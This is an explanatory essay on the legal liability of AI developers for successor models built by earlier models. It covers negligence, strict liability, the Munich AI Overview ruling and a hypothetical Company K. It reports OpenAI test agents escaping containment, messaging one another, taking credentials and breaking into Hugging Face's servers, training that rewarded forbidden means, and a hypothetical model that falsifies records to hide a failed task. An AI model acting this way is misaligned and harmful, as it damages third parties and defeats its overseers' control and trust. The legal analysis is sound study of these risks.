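# Legal responsibility of developers for AI systems whose successors they cannot fully control

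## Why companies carry the legal duties for AI, and what automated development changes

Developer responsibility for AI is the set of legal duties a company has because it made an AI system. The developer is the company that trains a model or has it trained. A deployer is anyone who uses someone else's model, such as a hospital, bank or private person. Most legal duties for AI fall on developers, and lawmakers generally wrote them assuming that engineers design a product, test it and sell it.

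That picture is becoming less accurate because AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building the next models. A developer may therefore be legally responsible for a successor model (one built wholly or partly by an earlier model) that none of its staff designed in detail or can reliably constrain. Lawyers and economists disagree about who should be responsible for such a model. It helps to know first what the duties are and why companies carry them.

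### The four legal tools

Liability is the oldest of the tools. Someone who suffers harm sues whoever is responsible and receives damages. The victim has to prove different things under different versions of liability. For example, an infusion pump might give a patient too much of a drug.

Under negligence, the patient must show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping a test that a careful firm would have run, and that this failure caused the overdose. If the manufacturer took reasonable care, it owes the patient nothing under this rule. Under product liability, the patient must show that the pump was defective rather than that the manufacturer was careless. In EU law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary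 of the current rules. Under strict liability in the full sense, the patient needs to show only that the pump caused the injury, and the manufacturer must pay however careful it was. Courts have long applied this rule to activities such as blasting with explosives.

(Lawyers often call product liability "strict" too, because the victim need not prove carelessness. The two come apart when a product with no defect hurts someone anyway. And in many American states a claim about a bad design turns on whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which lets the question of care back in.)

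It was long unclear whether software counted as a product, but the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles the question for Europe. Its recitals treat a developer of software, including an AI system, as a manufacturer, but exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*).

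Unlike damages, fines go to the state, and a regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule even if nobody was harmed. Many of these rules come from regulation, which tells developers in advance what to do, such as test a model or, under California's SB 53, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. In a recall, the company takes back or disables a product already in use. A withdrawal is milder and only stops further supply.

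The tools also differ in timing, which will matter for successors. A company pays damages after the injury, sometimes years later, and they deter it only if it can foresee having to pay. A testing duty applies before the sale. A recall limits harm that has already begun, if someone can still reach the product.

### Why the company is the target

An AI system has no legal personality, which means it cannot own property, make contracts, sue or be sued. It therefore has no money of its own to pay damages. Air Canada nevertheless tried to shift responsibility to its chatbot, which had promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused. The airline argued that the bot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but a Canadian tribunal sided with the passenger. The security researcher Bruce Schneier discusses the case in *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026).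 He argues that because a firm is liable for the mistakes of the writers or doctors it employs, the law would encourage it to replace them with AI if doing so let it escape that liability.

A more general argument for holding developers liable comes from economics. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In an invented example, a developer could catch a dangerous fault in a medical model by spending $2 million on tests before sale, while twenty hospitals would have to spend $500,000 each, or $10 million in total, to catch it after buying the model. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to run the cheaper tests. The developer is usually the cheapest cost avoider because it holds the training data, test results and code, and can fix a fault once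 for every customer.

The company that develops an AI system is not always best placed to prevent harm. If a nurse types a patient's weight in pounds where the form asks for kilograms, the hospital can probably prevent the error more cheaply than a software company on another continent. In the law-and-economics study *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) stresses that the people AI harms have very different degrees of control over its use. A driver chooses to travel in an autonomous car, but a hospital patient may not know that an AI system is involved, and so cannot bargain over the risk or avoid it.

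Another reason is that the developer earns money from the system, so it seems fair that it should bear the losses too. The developer can also usually pay more than an individual user could, though a small company may be unable to pay what a court would award. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, and it has less reason to be careful.

Herbosch concludes that AI systems fit ordinary product law fairly well, and that tort law (the law of civil wrongs) needs some adjustments but no overhaul. One adjustment would be to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a bad batch of steel. He sees special difficulty where a system is very complex or opaque, and where much of its benefit goes to people who never pay for it. In the second case, a developer that bears the full cost of accidents but collects only part of the benefit may hold back a useful product. His argument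 covers existing and foreseeable task-specific systems, so it offers less guidance on models that do the work of an AI laboratory.

Placing duties on the developer does not relieve the deployer of responsibility. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a man who asked an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as email or a web browser) to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised only the outreach, and the agent's developer could hardly have predicted the sponsorship. California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the system's autonomy as a complete defence but, as Yao points out, it does not specify how the user and the developer should divide the cost.

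### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

In a German case from 2026, judges considered several of these reasons. On 20 January, a Google search for the name of a Munich publishing house and the word *Betrugsmasche* (scam) produced an AI Overview, the machine-written text that Google places above its links. Google's own autocomplete suggested this combination of search terms. The overview began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps and to companies with which it had no connection. It cited as its source a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher. The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February, first by email and then through Google's online form, and later went to court.

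Google argued that it only displayed other people's information. German courts accept that argument for ordinary search results, so a search engine has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), dated 28 May, declined to apply this rule to the AI overviews. The judges treated the overview as a statement by Google because it used its own wording and contained claims found on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to the public, and in the English translation "only it has influence over the AI's offerings and the algorithms" behind it. Google could also have compared each overview with its sources, at least automatically.

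The judges also noted that victims could not sue the owners of the linked pages over the false claims, because those owners had never made them. If Google had to deal only with obvious violations, people an overview had defamed less obviously would have had no adequate remedy. The judges rejected Google's reply that readers could check the links themselves, since the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it.

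The court's reasoning about the risk of repetition bears directly on successor models, because it counted Google's incomplete control over its system against the company. Google pointed out that the offending text was already gone because machine learning had revised it. The court issued the order anyway, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, partly because Google had signed no binding undertaking and partly because nobody could reliably rule out the algorithms repeating the claims.

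Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability far from ordinary. Still, the ruling is narrow. It is an interim order from a regional court, and Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). It protects a company's reputation under a branch of German law that doesn't require claimants to prove carelessness to have a statement stopped, and it awards no damages. Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark dispute over overviews that pointed shoppers to cheap imitations of branded perfumes. It found that users would see those texts as a search format and that every statement in them had a matching link, so Google was not itself using the trademarks. The law firm SKW Schwarz, in *KI Flash* (2026), thinks the two decisions are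 compatible. On its reading, the further an AI text moves beyond its sources, the more likely a court is to treat it as the provider's own.

Schneier welcomes the Munich outcome even though it could be devastating for the product. He cites tests that found errors in about 10% of overviews and calculates that, at five trillion searches a year, Google would be publishing 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The figure assumes an overview on every search, so the real number is lower, but no staff could read all the overviews before publication even at a tenth of that volume. The Munich judges held Google responsible for sentences that no employee had written or seen, but they did not have to consider an algorithm that no employee had designed. In such a case, the remark that only Google had influence over the algorithms would need more support.

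### How AI systems build AI systems

Automated development is the use of AI systems to design, code, train or test new AI models with limited human review. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. By then, AI was an integral part of the research pipeline at leading companies. Some observers took this as a sign that full automation was coming and that people might lose the ability to understand and control the results, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

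1. Agents read the results of earlier experiments and propose changes to the next model, such as a new architecture or a different training method. A research team can argue over ten proposals in a week. If there are thousands, staff will probably see only those that another agent has ranked near the top.
2. Agents write the code that puts the chosen proposals into effect. A human reviewer can read a small change line by line. As the volume grows, the reviewer reads a sample, or reads an agent's description of the change in place of the change.
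3. The earlier model generates training data. It may write examples for the new model to imitate, or grade the new model's answers so that training pushes it towards answers with high grades. Review is hardest at this step. The material can run to billions of words, and a slight bias in the grading may be invisible in any single example.
4. Agents launch the training run, watch for faults, adjust settings and restart it after a crash. Staff may follow a handful of charts and never learn of an adjustment that left the charts looking normal.
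5. Agents test the finished model and summarise the results. If the earlier model also generated the training data, a mistake in its grasp of the task can end up in both the data and the tests, and the new model then passes. Managers who approve a release from the summary are relying on the earlier model for the inspection as well as for the product.

People can keep control of the goals, the budget and the decision to release throughout development. How much they check in between depends mostly on how much money the company is willing to spend and how much delay it will accept.

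Recursive self-improvement is the special case in which each generation becomes better at building the next. A company could automate every step above without achieving it if the new models were better at medicine or law but no better at AI research. Many people in the industry take the prospect seriously. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research through international coordination. According to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), one of the letter's claims was that the companies were close to fully automating the research.

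Automated development leaves some of the reasons for placing legal duties on companies intact. A successor has no more legal personality than its predecessor, and the developer still collects the revenue. But automation weakens two other reasons, that the developer knows its product and can prevent harm cheaply. A developer whose staff read summaries of the development work knows less about its product than one whose engineers wrote it, and may not know which test would have exposed a fault.

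But Calabresi's test compares parties with one another, and the customer who buys the successor knows even less about it than the developer. The developer also chose how little review to do. So the cheapest cost avoider will often be the same company as before, though prevention may now cost it more. This argument no longer holds if no affordable amount of review would have caught the fault. Liability can then influence only whether the company builds and sells the successor at all.

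### Three kinds of successor

How well the traditional reasons hold up also depends on where a successor comes from.

A company may build a successor model for internal use, meaning use inside the company before or without any release. That successor may be used to build the next model. The company owns the computers, holds any records and can shut the model down. People outside the company may not know the model exists, which makes it hard to regulate, but a victim could easily identify the company as the defendant.

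Outsiders may also build a successor from a released model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough computing power can train the model further or use it to develop a new one. The original developer cannot control those changes or recall the copies. The outsider may be anonymous or have no assets that a court can reach, and victims will then want to seek compensation from the original developer, who has money but made none of the changes.

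The hardest case is a successor trained by an ownerless system, meaning a running AI system that no identifiable person or company operates or can switch off. There would be no operator to sue, fine or order to recall the successor. A court could at most trace the successor back to whoever developed its ancestor, perhaps several generations earlier, and would have to decide how far back responsibility goes.

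### The case of Company K

An invented case can show how different rules apply to the same facts. Engineers at Company K develop Model 1 in the ordinary way and understand its design. K then has Model 1 build Model 2. Model 1 proposes the design, writes the code, generates the training data, runs the training and tests the result. K's staff approve a summary report. Model 2 builds Model 3 in the same way, and the staff approve another summary. K never releases Model 2 outside the company, but it sells Model 3 to a hospital to manage patient records.

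Model 3 corrupts dosing data in some of the records. Doctors and nurses rely on the figures, and forty patients suffer a total of $40 million in harm. The hospital loses $60 million in business.

The $40 million is for bodily injury, which all three versions of liability cover. The $60 million is pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property. Courts are generally reluctant to award it outside a contract, so the hospital would probably have to rely on whatever K promised when it sold the model. The hospital may also be a defendant, since it deployed the model and its own staff gave the wrong doses.

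Nobody at K chose or saw the change that corrupted the data. The patients' negligence claim depends heavily on whether a full review of Model 2's work would have caught the fault, which the example deliberately leaves open. Their product liability claim depends much less on that question, because software that corrupts doses is unlikely to be as safe as a patient may expect, regardless of what K's staff did.

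## The view that developers should answer only for carelessness

The simplest way to decide who pays for harm caused by a successor is to apply ordinary negligence law, under which the developer pays only if it was careless.

American courts could apply this rule without a new statute, because judges made most of negligence law and it already covers nearly everyone whose activities might injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) makes this point about the companies that build the most capable models. Those companies owe a duty of care to anyone they foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never used their products or signed a contract with them.

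Ramakrishnan defends the view at length in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article. He argues that negligence should be the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most legal scholars who have written about AI liability prefer other rules, but many of them wrote before such models existed and had self-driving cars or medical devices in mind.

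### The case for negligence

Courts have adapted negligence law to new technology before, without needing new legislation. In 1916 New York's highest court decided *MacPherson v. Buick*, in which a wooden car wheel had collapsed and injured the driver. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and sold the car to a dealer, so under the older rule it owed the driver no duty of care. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes care to the eventual user if it can foresee the danger, and that Buick could have found the bad wood by a reasonable inspection.

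This flexibility matters for successors because product liability generally applies to products that a company has supplied. Ramakrishnan lists internal use, the storage of model weights and open-source release among the activities that are hard to cover under product liability. Company K never sold Model 2, but a court hearing a negligence claim could still examine how K built and used it.

A negligence rule also spares careful developers from liability. Supporters consider this fair, and it eases the problem Herbosch raised, that developers hold back useful products because much of the benefit goes to people who never pay for them. A court applying negligence can consider these wider benefits when it decides how much care was reasonable.

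Van der Merwe and colleagues also see practical advantages in negligence law over regulation. A regulator has to write its rules in advance, usually knowing less about the technology than the companies do, whereas a court can wait for the facts of a particular accident. Lobbyists would also find it harder to win over the courts of fifty states than a single agency. Even so, the three would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Where both exist, breaking a safety regulation is strong evidence of carelessness, but complying with it does not usually prove that the company was careful.

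### The five elements and Company K

To win in negligence, a claimant must prove a duty of care, a breach of it, factual cause, legal cause and damage.

K clearly owes the forty patients a duty, because faulty hospital software can injure people. Whether it owes the hospital a duty over the $60 million is a harder question, because that loss is purely economic. Ramakrishnan proposes widening the duty so that developers answer for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Suppose Model 3 had falsified the records to conceal a task it had failed. That would look like fraud if a human clerk did it, so the hospital might recover its losses from K. If the model had merely mixed up two units of measurement, the hospital would still have to rely on its contract.

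Breach is harder to establish. The patients could argue that K was careless simply because it let Model 1 develop Model 2. A court probably wouldn't accept that alone, since companies often delegate work to suppliers, and courts normally consider whether they chose, instructed and checked those suppliers with care. Buick was free to buy its wheels from another company, but it lost because it did not inspect them. K is in a weak position on inspection because its staff approved Model 2 based on a report Model 1 had written about its own work. The patients' better argument is therefore that K did not adequately review the work it delegated.

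How much review is adequate? A common starting point is the test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man who should have been aboard was away, as he had been for 21 hours. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), and decided that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. Under his formula, a company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

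B < P × L.

Most precautions only make an accident less likely, so P here is the reduction in probability that the precaution achieves.

Suppose a full human review of Model 2 costs $3 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million loss from 2% to 1%. The review lowers the expected loss by only $1 million, so K is not negligent if it skips the review. If the possible loss is $1 billion, the same review lowers the expected loss by $10 million, and skipping it is negligent. Skipping the review becomes negligent once the possible loss exceeds $300 million.

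For successors, the result depends heavily on which losses the court counts. A fault in Model 2 can pass into everything it helps build. If K plans to have it build five products, and the review cuts the risk of a $100 million loss from 2% to 1% for each, the expected saving is $5 million and the review is worth its price. So the formula gives a company more reason to check a model that builds other models than one that only answers customers' questions.

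The probabilities are the weak part of this calculation, because nobody has the accident statistics to say whether the review lowers the risk by one percentage point or by 0.2. If it's 0.2, the review prevents only $2 million in expected losses, even when the accident would cost $1 billion, and K may skip it after all.

The patients must next prove factual cause, meaning that they would have escaped harm if K had taken proper care. Civil courts generally require them to show that this is more likely than not. If experts persuade the court that a full review would have caught the fault seven times in ten, the patients have proved cause and can recover in full. If the figure is four in ten, they recover nothing, even though a full review would have prevented four in ten such accidents.

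Under this rule, K's defence gets stronger as successors become harder to understand, because a review becomes less likely to catch any particular fault and K's lawyers can argue that the missing review made no difference. The patients could reply that K should never have sold a hospital a model that nobody could check. If the court accepts that as the breach, factual cause is easy to prove, because the harm would not have happened without the sale. But the court would then be judging whether K should have been in this line of business at all, and courts in negligence cases seldom do that.

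Legal cause limits liability to harm that is closely enough related to the carelessness. K must have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, but not exactly how it would happen. In the Scottish case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy who had been playing there. The House of Lords found for the boy because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. Likewise, injury from wrong medical data is an obvious danger of faulty hospital software, even if K had no idea that Model 3 would corrupt dosing data.

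Models 2 and 3 probably do not break the chain of causation. An intervening act can relieve the original wrongdoer of liability, typically when another person does something the wrongdoer could not have foreseen. Model 2 is not a legal person, and K had assigned it the task that produced the fault. The doctors and nurses don't break the chain either, because hospitals keep dosing records so that staff can rely on them.

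The answer might differ if an outsider had retrained the model, or if the injury came many generations after K's mistake. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider foreseeability rather vague and pliable, and observe that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because it seems unfair to make the defendant pay. A court might say this of an injury caused by a Model 9 but not of one caused by Model 3.

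The patients can easily prove damage, since they suffered $40 million of bodily harm. A near miss gives nobody a claim, so if a pharmacist had spotted every wrong dose in time, K would owe the patients nothing, however careless it had been.

### The breach of Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 raised several of these issues. OpenAI was internally testing the hacking skills of several models, with weaker safeguards than its public products have, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

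The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

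The intrusion began on 10 and 11 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out that its own agents were behind the attack. The company credits its own investigation, but California's later complaint alleges that Hugging Face told OpenAI (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The two accounts may be compatible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a conference talk by OpenAI. According to this reconstruction, OpenAI's investigators asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that it had already done so, and realised that their own agents were the attackers.

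A negligence claim would depend more on what OpenAI knew beforehand. In late May one of its teams saw agents going online without permission and leaving one another messages on an internal server. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided that the test could go on. In early July the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, the tests resumed, and the break-in followed within days. OpenAI says the people who led the July response did not realise the significance of what the other team had seen in May. That explanation may not help the company in court, since the law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their work as known to their employer.

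On these facts, someone suing OpenAI in negligence would have a decent case. A pause in June would have delayed some research, and a jury could weigh that delay against the danger of letting models with hacking skills reach other companies' computers. Without the resumed tests, the July attack would not have happened as it did. The kind of harm was also foreseeable. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had illustrated careless development with a company whose researchers let a computer worm escape from the test environment while testing a model's abilities.

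OpenAI could answer that it did respond on 5 July, that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about, and that the warnings look clear only in hindsight. It might also try to shift part of the blame to Hugging Face, whose systems contained some of those flaws.

The dispute is about what a model did, not who built it, so the incident does not test a chain of successors. Still, Axios reports that OpenAI's investigators found training had sometimes rewarded agents for using forbidden means to reach an answer. A developer can therefore strengthen a dangerous habit that none of its staff chose, as happened with Company K.

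### The lawsuits and the hacking statutes

Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he has no plans to, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. In July he asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

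On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint. LASST wants court orders, including one against further unauthorised access, but no damages. Because it brought the claim through California's Unfair Competition Law, it has to show that it was itself injured, and it points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and the public about the incident. LASST cites AB 316 to rule out the defence that the agents acted by themselves. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

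On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its testing. It wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. Stanciuc reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI has told the state it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Reports up to the day of the state's filing mention no ruling in either case.

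Neither suit, as reported, includes a negligence claim. This makes sense, because negligence mainly provides damages for an injured party, and the claimants mostly want to change OpenAI's behaviour. But both suits could therefore succeed without any court saying what reasonable care requires.

Florida pleaded both negligence and strict liability in a June suit over ChatGPT's risks to the public, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a separate private suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

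The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers computer break-ins, requires intent. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks that a human who did what the agents did would probably have broken the Act. But no person directed the agents, and no court has decided how to establish intent in such a case. A claimant cannot rely on carelessness instead, because Congress barred civil claims under the Act for the negligent design of software.

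A US appeals court considered a related issue on 5 August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's AI agents had covertly entered private customer accounts, and the court held that Amazon's claim under the Act was unlikely to succeed. The Independent Tribune notes, however, that those agents were working for human users. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on agents that break into a system nobody asked them to enter.

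LASST faces a similar problem under the California statute, which covers someone who "knowingly" gains access or causes it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. Even if that is true, knowing that agents break rules is different from knowing that they are inside Hugging Face's servers. The state says the attack lasted about two and a half days. It was long over by 20 July, when OpenAI says it learned that the agents had been in the servers.

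### Problems with relying on negligence

No court has yet said what reasonable care means when one model builds another. Judges usually look to industry practice, but an entire industry can be lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible. By the same reasoning, a lab could not excuse a poor review by proving that its rivals' reviews were just as poor.

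OpenAI's remark that every major lab has this problem could therefore hurt the company. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models broke into other companies' systems, and each further incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

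Case law may also be too slow to fill the gap. A claim can take years to reach judgment, and the parties settle most viable claims before then, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. A developer could train several generations of successors before the first ruling.

Evidence is another problem, because the defendant holds nearly all of it. K's patients know what dose they received, but K has the training records, the test results and the summary its staff approved. A court can order K to hand these over only after someone sues, and even a state can struggle to get evidence. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and his complaint says the company sent back mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

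Ramakrishnan would ease the burden of proof by borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. A claimant could go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or if it clearly fell short of the safety people may legitimately expect. Both K's patients and Hugging Face could probably use this doctrine. The reform would bring negligence closer to strict liability, though a developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

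Ramakrishnan defends a negligence rule but does not consider it sufficient, because he thinks no liability rule can solve one problem. A developer that investigates its models' dangers and publishes what it finds produces evidence for people who may sue it. LASST's complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's own technical report and on an independent report that came out the same day. If the company had looked less closely or published less, LASST would have had less evidence. He therefore concludes that the United States urgently needs regulation that applies before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

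Finally, victims bear whatever risk remains after reasonable care. In the example with the $1 billion loss, K avoids liability by paying for the $3 million review, but a 1% chance of the loss remains. That expected loss of $10 million falls on patients who could not have made the model safer. In the $100 million example, K may skip the review, and the patients and the hospital bear the full 2% risk. Supporters can reply that the law routinely leaves people with the cost of blameless accidents. That reply is weaker for successors if even a careful review catches few of their faults, because careful developers would then not be liable for most of the risk.

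## The view that developers should pay however careful they were

Supporters of strict liability would make the developer, rather than patients and bystanders, bear the risk that remains after reasonable care. They argue that some activities stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out, and that whoever chooses such an activity and profits from it should pay for the harm it causes.

In a few areas, the law already holds people liable for harm however careful they were. In many places, a tiger's owner must compensate anyone it mauls, even if the cage was sound. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI similarly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he disagrees with van der Merwe and colleagues, who saw liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

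### From a flooded mine to abnormally dangerous activities

The doctrine goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a mill owner, hired competent engineers and contractors to build a reservoir in Lancashire. They found disused mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water broke through the shafts and flooded a nearby coal mine worked by Thomas Fletcher. The House of Lords made Rylands pay, although he had not been careless himself and knew nothing about the shafts. In the lower court, Justice Blackburn had reasoned that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril".

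Company K is in much the same position as Rylands, who delegated the work and never saw the fault. But K's patients could not sue under the rule in England today, because English judges have since limited it to damage to neighbouring land.

American courts took the idea further. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises the case law in "Restatements", which courts often follow although they are not binding. Its Second Restatement (1977) lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

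- a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings
- a likelihood that the harm will be great
- an inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care
- the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The Third Restatement (2010) reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be a matter of common usage. Driving fails the second requirement because nearly everybody does it.

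Courts apply these tests sparingly. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic and flammable chemical had leaked from a tank car in a rail yard near Chicago, and the clean-up cost almost $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable. He reasoned that strict liability is for risks that remain even when people take ordinary care, but this leak had probably happened because somebody failed to maintain or inspect the car properly, which negligence law can deal with.

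### Would building a successor count?

Posner's reasoning is a problem for the claim that training successors *with little review* is abnormally dangerous. If more review would remove most of the danger, the developer has been careless, and negligence law is enough. K's patients would do better to argue that having AI build powerful models is dangerous even with full review.

If experts say that a full review would have caught the fault only four times in ten, the patients' negligence claim fails for lack of factual cause. Under strict liability, the same figure would help them, because it is some evidence that reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. They would still have to prove that Model 3 corrupted their records, but not that a better review would have prevented the harm.

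A court's ruling on common usage is harder to predict. Few companies train the most capable models, and fewer still leave much of the work to AI. But the Third Restatement's commentary treats electric wires and gas mains as common even where a single company runs them, because they reach most buildings in a community. A developer could argue that its models are just as widespread. The patients could reply that the dangerous activity is building the models, which hospitals and households don't do.

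Liability also depends on the type of harm. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI poses a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, and he treats OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face as a perfect example. He would hold a model's host and its user jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. But he concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, and that applying it to stolen data and lost money would stretch it. The traditional rule would probably cover neither the Hugging Face breach nor the hospital's $60 million of lost business in the case of Company K.

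Courts may also be reluctant to call a popular technology abnormally dangerous. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. That seems right for AI in general. But a judge could class a narrower activity, the automated development of the most capable models, as abnormally dangerous without saying the same of every chatbot, though no court has yet had to decide the question.

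A legislature could settle the question by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that the institute, a nonprofit working on AI governance, wrote for American states. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. A frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

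- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The bill covers successors more explicitly than the common law does. It would extend liability along a "chain of development", including to developers whose work on "any predecessor model" contributed to the harmful capabilities, unless their contribution was too remote. Any developer in the chain could have to pay the full amount and then seek contributions from the others. It would be no defence that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

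Company K's forty patients would get nothing from this bill, because forty injuries are far below the threshold. They would have to rely on negligence or product liability claims, which the bill preserves.

### How strict liability affects the decision to automate

Supporters also use an argument that the economist Steven Shavell worked out in 1980. Under a negligence rule, a company takes the precautions that are worth their cost, because doing so lets it escape liability. It then has no financial reason to consider the harm that remains, so it may do too much of a dangerous activity even while doing it carefully. Under strict liability it pays for that harm too, so it also has to weigh how much of the activity to do, which economists call the activity level.

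The full review of Model 2 still left a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, an expected loss of $10 million. Suppose K could build three such successors in a year and, after paying for the reviews, would earn $50 million from the first, $20 million from the second and $6 million from the third. Under negligence, K would build all three. Under strict liability, it would build only the first two, because the third would earn less than the $10 million in damages K could expect to pay.

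Strict liability doesn't necessarily make K more careful with the successors it does build. K buys the review under either rule. If a precaution costs more than it saves, a strictly liable company will rationally skip it and pay for the accidents.

The rule may also change how K builds its models. Suppose human engineers could design a successor for $8 million more than Model 1 would cost, and their closer understanding would reduce the remaining risk from 1% to 0.1%. The expected loss would fall by $9 million, so a strictly liable K would hire the engineers. Under Hand's formula, K would in theory be negligent if it did not hire them, but the patients would have to persuade a court that using AI for the design was itself careless, and they would need K's data to work out the figures.

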